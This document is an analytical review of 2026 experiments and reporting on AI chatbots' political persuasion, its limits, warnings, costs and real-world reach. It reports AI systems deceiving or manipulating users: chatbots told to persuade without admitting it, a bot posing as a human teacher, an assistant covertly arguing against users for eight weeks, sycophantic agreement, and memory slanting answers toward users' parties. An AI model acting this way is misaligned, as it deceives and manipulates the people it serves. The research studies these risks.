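The AI's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. The British researchers told it to follow one of eight strategies, and the most effective was to provide as much information as possible. That strategy moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the AI to imitate deep canvassing was less effective than telling it only to be persuasive. This doesn't contradict the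 doorstep experiments, which concerned prejudice and measured opinions days later.

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI outperformed expert human persuaders and won over more initial opponents. The number of facts it supplied may also help explain its lead. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on information. Few people could type that many in a few minutes, so part of the AI's lead may come from the written format.

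The comparison between the AI and human experts is better evidence about opponents than any comparison between opponents and supporters. Opponents who talked to the AI had as much room to change their views as those who talked to the experts, and were just as likely to drift toward the middle, so neither factor can explain why the AI persuaded more of them. But the comparison covers only opponents who had agreed to take part.

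## Telling people that the chatbot is biased or trying to persuade them

In the conspiracy and election dialogues, people who distrusted AI changed their minds less, but that doesn't show distrust was the reason. Someone who distrusts chatbots may also distrust newspapers and universities, and would discount the same facts from any source. To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers can give a random group of participants a reason to distrust the chatbot and compare them with the rest. Several experiments published in 2026 did this with a short message just before the conversation.

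### An accusation of bias against one's own party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The main analysis included 2,144 people who agreed at least moderately with one or more of these claims. Each person discussed a claim they agreed with for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). The model had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view, which they all opposed at the start, without inventing evidence.

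Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. Republicans read about liberal media and academic sources, and Democrats about cable news and conservative websites.

Half of the people who read this accusation also learned about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. They also saw a photograph of him with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

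| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the claim (0–4 scale) | Reduction compared with no message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – | – |
| General caution about AI bias | 1.17 | 2% (not significant) | – |
| Training data favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| The same, with Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% | 16% to 40% |

The figures for the general caution follow from the regression tables in the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. That caution was nonpartisan, but it was also gentler than the other messages and assured readers that AI companies try to reduce bias. So the comparison can't show whether the other messages worked because they were partisan or because they were blunter.

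The strongest message also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among people who began strongly convinced of the claim, 34.4% of those who saw no message gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read about Altman.

Republicans who saw no message were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Accusations of bias raised this suspicion in both parties, after which the parties no longer differed significantly. The accusations also reduced persuasion in both parties. The reduction was larger among Democrats, but that difference could easily be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant differences by strength of partisanship, hostility to the other party or earlier trust in AI, but they had chosen their sample size to measure the average effect, so they could have missed moderate differences.

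### More argument, not less effort

People might resist a distrusted chatbot by ignoring it or by arguing with it. To find out which, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare about 60,000 pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive. People who had read the strongest accusation wrote more and argued more, but they weren't detectably more dismissive.

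This resembles how Taber and Lodge's students worked hardest at criticizing arguments they disliked, and DiGiuseppe and Robison consider it closest to what theories of motivated reasoning predict. But the message changed what people believed about the source, and perhaps also what they wanted to believe. A fair-minded person who hears that an adviser is biased would also question the adviser's claims and give them less weight. So the experiment shows that an accusation of partisan bias causes resistance, but not that the resistance is motivated.

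The accusation reduced persuasion more than a party leader's disagreement did. In experiments by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, messages worked about as well on people who knew that their leader took the other side as on people who didn't. A voter can disagree with a leader on one policy and remain loyal, but may be warier of a speaker who seems to work for the other party.

A more hostile setting may reduce persuasion further. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an experiment by Jin Woo Kim on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law. Information about the law moved opinion by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when Kim first strengthened people's party identity and then presented the information rudely. Because Kim changed both together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

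### A warning that AI can be told to persuade

A warning can also work without mentioning a political party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. They tested a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

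In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale (0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A version that also revealed which side the AI would argue for reduced it by 3.5 points. The two versions did not differ significantly, so people apparently didn't need to know the AI's position to become more resistant.

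Averaged over both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (37% to 59%). The reduction did not vary significantly by topic. General trust in AI hardly fell, so the warnings seem to have made people warier of the conversation they were having, but not of chatbots in general. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan accusation did lower general trust in AI, by 0.10 standard deviations.

The interval around the 48% understates its uncertainty. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the result was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight topics differently, so they needn't agree exactly. But if unwarned people change a lot on some topic by chance, the percentage reduction for that topic looks larger and more precise, and counts for more in the average. This could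 make the 48% too high.

### Why the comparison is clean but the change is not

The before-and-after change in these experiments is a poor measure of persuasion. Orchinik and Rand had the AI argue against each participant's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started between 40 and 60 on the scale. Extreme answers usually drift toward the middle when people are asked again, and here that was also the direction the AI was pushing. No group had an unrelated conversation, which would have shown how large the drift was.

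The comparison between warned and unwarned people doesn't have this problem, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected drift. Suppose unwarned people move 8 points, 5 from persuasion and 3 from drift. Warned people also drift 3 points, but persuasion moves them only 2, so they move 5 in total, and the 3-point difference between the groups is the effect of the warning.

The percentage is still distorted, because researchers divide the difference by a change that includes drift. In this example they would report that the warning reduced persuasion by 3/8, or 38%, although it removed 3/5, or 60%. DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% has the same weakness, because they selected people who agreed with a false claim and gave all of them a persuasive conversation. If drift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20-point fall, the strongest accusation removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%.

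Dropout could also hide part of a warning's effect if the most suspicious people leave after reading it. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of unwarned people left after random assignment, compared with 10.3% of those who got the general warning and 11.6% of those who got the specific one. These differences were not statistically significant.

### Identity labels and persuasive intent

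A label such as "AI-generated" tells people who or what is speaking. Telling them that the speaker is biased or wants to change their minds also gives them a reason to doubt what they hear. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label and a statement of intent in the same experiment, in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies.

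A third of participants saw no notice, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. Another third saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and their support rose by 13.1 points. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including orders to persuade them and not to admit it. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

This is better evidence than Orchinik and Rand's percentage that a warning can halve persuasion. The chatbot's position did not depend on the participant's starting view, and starting views averaged 50 out of 100, so upward and downward drift should roughly cancel. However, the researchers chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in an earlier study. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist.

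Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it gave people no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked with an AI chatbot.

That can't explain the result for written messages in Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy argument. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument, so the AI label was news to many readers. Yet that label changed the argument's effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (−1.7 to 2.0). The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the researchers deliberately chose issues that don't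 divide the parties.

In some of the conspiracy dialogue experiments, but not in others, participants were less persuaded when they knew they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a human. Ballot and colleagues found this gap for COVID-19 conspiracy theories and, in an exploratory analysis, linked much of it to participants seeing the AI as less neutral. If people already suspect AI of taking sides, telling them only that a chatbot is an AI may have much the same effect as telling them it is biased.

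Labels matter more when the strength of the evidence depends on its source. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. The source matters less for an argument about rent control, which can be just as good whoever wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.

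### Warnings with little effect

Some warnings make people think less of a chatbot without making it less influential. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

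Warnings had little effect in two other settings. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, an abstract reproduced by beSpacific, reports that people's views shifted in the direction of a biased autocomplete tool's suggestions whether or not researchers warned them about it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered a shopping chatbot's success rate from about 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

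One possible explanation is that a warning works best on people who already want to resist. If a chatbot has just told someone that he was right to shout at his brother, he has little reason to look for flaws in its reasoning, but an opponent of a policy can use the warning as a reason to doubt the chatbot. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of disclosing the chatbot's intent depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand. Users of the writing tool may have failed to resist it for another reason, since most didn't notice its bias.

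### One message and years of distrust

About three-quarters of the attitude change remained after the strongest partisan accusation, and about half remained after the disclosure of persuasive intent. Much of the change may have remained because many participants never came to distrust the chatbot, so these results don't necessarily show that good arguments work on people who do. If an accusation convinced 35 people in 100 that ChatGPT is biased against them and had no effect on the others, a 28% fall in average persuasion would mean that persuasion fell by 80% among those 35 (0.28 / 0.35).

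Long-standing distrust could also be stronger than any distrust created by a single screen of text. A loyal partisan may have heard for years, from friends and politicians she admires, that a company is working against people like her. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read one message from researchers they didn't know, then had a courteous conversation that might have reassured them. But repetition can weaken a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to a notice they see before every chat.

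Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to take part before seeing a warning. Of the 1,025 people who reached Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notices, only 15 left before the chat began, and 10 of those 15 had read about the chatbot's intent. Leaving meant abandoning a paid survey, whereas a voter who gets the same notice from a campaign can just close the window.

Distrust could therefore reduce the number of people who start a conversation as well as the effect of each conversation. After the strongest accusation, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If an accusation cut the effect of a conversation by 28% and the number of people who start one by a third, the average effect on everyone offered the chat would fall by about 52% (1 − 0.72 × 0.67).

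## Getting people outside survey panels to talk to a political chatbot

Most experiments on AI persuasion can't count the people who would close the window as soon as a political chatbot appeared. Chen and colleagues tried to count them by advertising such a chatbot to ordinary social media users in early 2025. They then combined the response with two survey experiments to estimate what a campaign would pay to win a vote by conversation. They estimated that chatbots are cheaper than video ads, but this result depends on treating the two very differently.

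### Chatbots against campaign videos

In the first survey experiment, one group chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose undocumented students couldn't afford college. The chat raised the share of people who supported the policy by 15.5 percentage points and the video by 15.7. Five weeks later the effects were 6.9 and 7.0 points. In about half of the chats the AI posed as Nicole, a second-grade teacher from El Paso, but this made no detectable difference.

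Campaign ads are usually much shorter than three minutes, so Chen and colleagues used ads of 30 to 60 seconds in their second experiment. They also used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and added two more policies. The table shows how many percentage points each message added to the share of people on its side, compared with an unrelated video. The standard errors are between 1.5 and 2.4 points.

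| Position argued for | Chatbot, everyone | Ad, everyone | Chatbot, opponents | Ad, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 14.9 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| No increase in the minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 10.1 |

Across the three policies, the chatbot and the ads won over equal shares of people, and opponents responded to both about as much as the whole sample did. On tuition and the minimum wage, opponents were slightly less likely than average to switch sides. Because that average includes people who already agreed with the message and so couldn't switch, people in the middle must have switched more often than opponents. On the original five-point scale, which also counts a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", opponents moved further than average on all three policies.

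Newer models have been more persuasive than ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models released by mid-2025. The models raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad. The minimum wage ad failed to load in this study, so its estimate is an adjusted figure from the earlier one.

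### Advertising a conversation on Meta

Chen and colleagues first ran ads on Meta that invited people to talk with the chatbot without being paid. The ads cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. Of these, 650 clicked and 55 typed at least one statement, about 1 in 260 of the accounts reached.

A second set of ads offered a $1 gift card. This time 8,253 people saw the ad and 102 typed at least one statement, or about 1 in 80. The payment attracted many people who had no interest in talking. 248 people took the survey and 168 gave an email address to collect the dollar, so at least 66 claimed it without typing a statement.

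In the median conversation from the paid ads, the user wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument. The median panel conversation in the second survey experiment had four turns and 89 words from the participant. Both groups could earn money, so payment alone doesn't produce a conversation. Panel members may already be more talkative, or they may worry more about having their work rejected.

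Even the Meta figures may be higher than a campaign would get, because a university ran the ads. Chen and colleagues note that people tend to respond more to university sponsors than to others.

### What a vote costs

A campaign's cost per vote depends on what it pays to expose one person to the message and on how likely that person is to change their mind:

cost per vote = cost per exposure / (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)

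Chen and colleagues put the survey effect at 5 percentage points for both chatbots and ads, based on the five-week follow-up. A conversation cost $2.39 through the Prolific panel, $2.64 through the paid Meta ads and $3.68 through the unpaid ones. Assuming the effect would be just as large outside the survey, they estimated a cost per vote of about $48 for the cheapest conversations and $74 for the most expensive. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75.

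The cost estimate for ads uses the price of an unskippable YouTube ad, about 5 cents per showing, and the assumption that only 1% of the effect survives. This gives $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01), or $100 per vote.

The 1% comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Chen and colleagues told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points in a survey experiment, and asked how much of that effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a real YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts overestimate persuasion.

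They also used the highest of their ad prices, the roughly $50 per thousand showings that practitioners said the 2024 campaigns had paid. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. If only 1% of the effect survived, using Google's upper figure would reduce the cost of a vote from $100 to about $16.

Calling either result a "vote" overstates it. The 5 points are a change in support for in-state tuition for immigrants, and someone who comes to favor that policy may still vote for a candidate who opposes it. The overstatement applies to both methods, so it makes the dollar amounts less believable without changing which method looks cheaper.

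### Applying the experts' median

The table shows how the costs change with the share of the survey effect that remains. The first row is Chen and colleagues' estimate, and the other rows use the same prices with different shares.

| Share that survives for ads | Share that survives for chatbots | Cost per vote, ads | Cost per vote, chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 2% | 100% | $50 | $48–$74 |
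| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |

If the experts' median of 14% is applied to both ads and chatbots, ads are about 50 to 75 times cheaper. But no expert gave a figure for chatbots, and 14% could well be too low for them, because an ad can play when the viewer isn't watching, while the chatbot estimates count only people who typed something. On the other hand, the estimates assume that a conversation has the same full effect on someone who typed one sentence as it has on a panel member.

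The ranking doesn't depend on the figure for chatbots. If ads keep 14% of their effect, they are cheaper even if chatbots keep all of theirs. Chatbots are cheaper only if ads keep less than about 2%. Newer models are more persuasive, but that doesn't change the ranking either. If a conversation were twice as persuasive, a vote would cost $24 to $37, which is still several times $7.

Chen and colleagues call their calculation a bounding exercise, and leaning toward overestimation is reasonable when judging how dangerous a technology might be. They still conclude that chatbots don't pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, mainly because campaigns can't recruit enough people to talk to them. The reworked figures strengthen that conclusion. The $48 is better read as the least a vote might cost than as a forecast. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t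 panic, yet*, cites the comparison with $100 as a sign that AI persuasion is now very cheap, but the comparison doesn't show this.

The same assumptions affect estimates of how many votes each recruitment method could gain. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, who would yield 5,500 votes if they all chatted. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would gain 57,000 votes, and that a month of YouTube ads seen by 42 million people would gain 21,000. Using the experts' median raises the YouTube figure to 294,000.

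### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns now also start conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns used AI to text with voters, mostly to hear their concerns but sometimes to change their minds. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

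The largest effort with published numbers came before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The text offered answers from a "virtual assistant" about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 people responded.

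| Offer | People or texts | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, unpaid | 14,523 accounts | 55 typed a statement | 0.4% |
| Meta ad, $1 payment | 8,253 people | 102 typed a statement | 1.2% |
| Wisconsin texts | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| Texts by Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |
| A campaign in Washington | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 replied | 2% |

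Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for campaigns, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond, but its own totals imply 1%. The figures may both be right, since one voter can receive several texts and a reply of "stop" is a response but not a conversation. The Washington figures and a peak response rate of 4.77% elsewhere, both reported by TelcoNews US, also come from a vendor.

A reply is weak evidence of whether the voter was an opponent. In the Washington campaign, nearly 14% of the people who engaged went on to donate, and opponents rarely send money. Wisconsin's list deliberately excluded firm opponents. NPR also spoke with a woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day and finds them extremely annoying. A better chatbot won't reach avoiders like her, because the AI isn't used until they reply.

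Texting isn't obviously cheaper than advertising either. If a text costs 3 cents and 1% of people reply, each conversation costs $3, about the same as on Meta.

These are all counts of replies, and no one seems to have published a randomized trial of whether the texts changed any votes. Taylor's easy win isn't evidence either way, because even if the 10,000 people who replied had moved toward her by 10 points on average, she would have gained only 1,000 votes, or less than 0.1 points across everyone texted.

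A simple trial that left a random half of voters untexted would need nearly 4 million people in each half to detect a 0.1-point gain reliably, several times the length of the Wisconsin list. Adding a placebo conversation would help a great deal. The chatbot could argue for Taylor with half of the people who replied and explain only how and where to vote to the other half. With 5,000 people in each group, all of whom answered a later survey, the margin of error would be about 2 points. This trial would measure the effect on people who reply to campaign texts, which is the effect a campaign needs to know when deciding whether to buy the service.

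### Does reach matter more than persuasiveness?

A response rate of 1% supports the argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness and so usually matters more. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. That lead is remarkable by the standards of persuasion research, but a fundraiser who was a third as persuasive and reached ten times as many people could still raise over three times as much. Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one.

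Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world at all. He expects that we would have seen them by now if they had, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a half-point shift in a national election would be invisible without a control group, and few persuaders have tried to measure such a shift. The lack of visible effects does count against a 10-point effect on the general public.

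A larger audience adds nothing if the extra people don't respond. Campaign contact close to a general election, for example, reaches millions of Americans but has an average effect near zero.

The main reply to the argument is that exposure to AI is getting much cheaper. Campaigns have to pay for each conversation they start, but not for those voters start themselves, such as by asking ChatGPT about tariffs.

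### How many people ask AI about politics

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a group at Princeton University, cites two surveys of how many American adults have used AI for election information. The Pew Research Center found 8%, while the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found 40%. The researchers attribute the difference to how the surveys ask the question.

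A person might use a chatbot to look up a polling place, learn what a tariff is, or compare two Senate candidates. A survey question about getting election news from chatbots would probably capture only the comparison, and perhaps not even that, while a question about any election-related use of AI would capture all three. Respondents may also count the AI summaries above search results as AI use. In another Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they see these summaries at least sometimes.

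Other figures suggest that fewer than 40% of adults deliberately asked a chatbot about the election. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them, so roughly 21% of adults used chatbots to search for information on any topic. For 40% of adults to have asked about the election, four in five chatbot users would have to have done so. The 40% figure therefore probably includes search summaries or other brief encounters, or comes from a sample that uses AI more.

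Even 8% is several times the share of people who replied to the Wisconsin texts. But a voter who asks a chatbot a question hasn't agreed to hear a campaign's case, and the campaign doesn't control the reply, though it can try to influence it through what it publishes. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal group that recruits candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads the team behind a system called CampSight, and so has a tool to promote.

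The company that runs a chatbot has far more control over it than any candidate does. Chen, Kalla and Le worry about malicious actors gaining control of an AI that people treat as an authority. They could reach many opponents who would delete a campaign text, because people who avoid campaigns don't necessarily avoid ChatGPT.

### Answers that lean toward the user's own party

Chatbot memory may already be making it harder to reach opponents. In the last four days before the midterms, the Princeton group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side), without being given the memory setting.

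Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the setting doesn't change. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.6 points.

The researchers found that ChatGPT's memory changed the slant of its answers by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The change was largest for questions about news, and it seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since tone and sources hardly differed. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on.

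Individual answers could change much more. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to support for the Senate and got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. The answer with memory left out most of the case for the other side. A Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

This is a small obstacle for a persuader who hopes to reach opponents through their own chatbots, because an average change of 0.1 points leaves nearly all of the opposing information in place. The results are also preliminary. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and a partisan who instead asks why the other side's candidate is corrupt may get a more one-sided answer than memory alone would produce. The audit measured what ChatGPT wrote, so it can't show whether any of the 160 people changed their minds.

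### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

One field experiment has tested a chatbot that tries to persuade people while they use it for their own purposes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first was unmodified. The second looked like an ordinary chatbot but argued against the user's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The third was also unmodified, but its users then had one openly persuasive conversation.

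Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point of support for the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

This study came closer than any other AI study to an avoider's situation. The participants had agreed to join a study and use its chatbot, so they weren't avoiding AI. But people in the hidden persuasion group had not agreed to discuss the policy, and they could go eight weeks without mentioning it. The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, so they all started out opposed to the position it argued for.

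The 1 point is an average over everyone in the group. It could mean that the policy came up for one user in ten and the chatbot moved those users by 10 points, or that the policy came up for everybody and the chatbot moved them by only 1 point on average. A hidden persuader could produce a much larger average shift on a subject that people ask about constantly, such as a presidential election, but only in the first case.

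An effect this small is also hard to tell from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis ignored people's earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier answers might halve that margin, but it would still be larger than the effect of 0.034.

If the 1-point shift is real, though, about 5% of people would have to accept an open invitation to a conversation that moves them by 21 points for the invitation to match it (0.05 × 21 ≈ 1). At the 1% who responded to the Meta ads and campaign texts, the invitation would move the average by about 0.2 points. A company that slanted its own assistant could therefore shift more opinion than a campaign that invited the same people to a debate, even if the assistant had a far weaker effect on each person who heard the argument.
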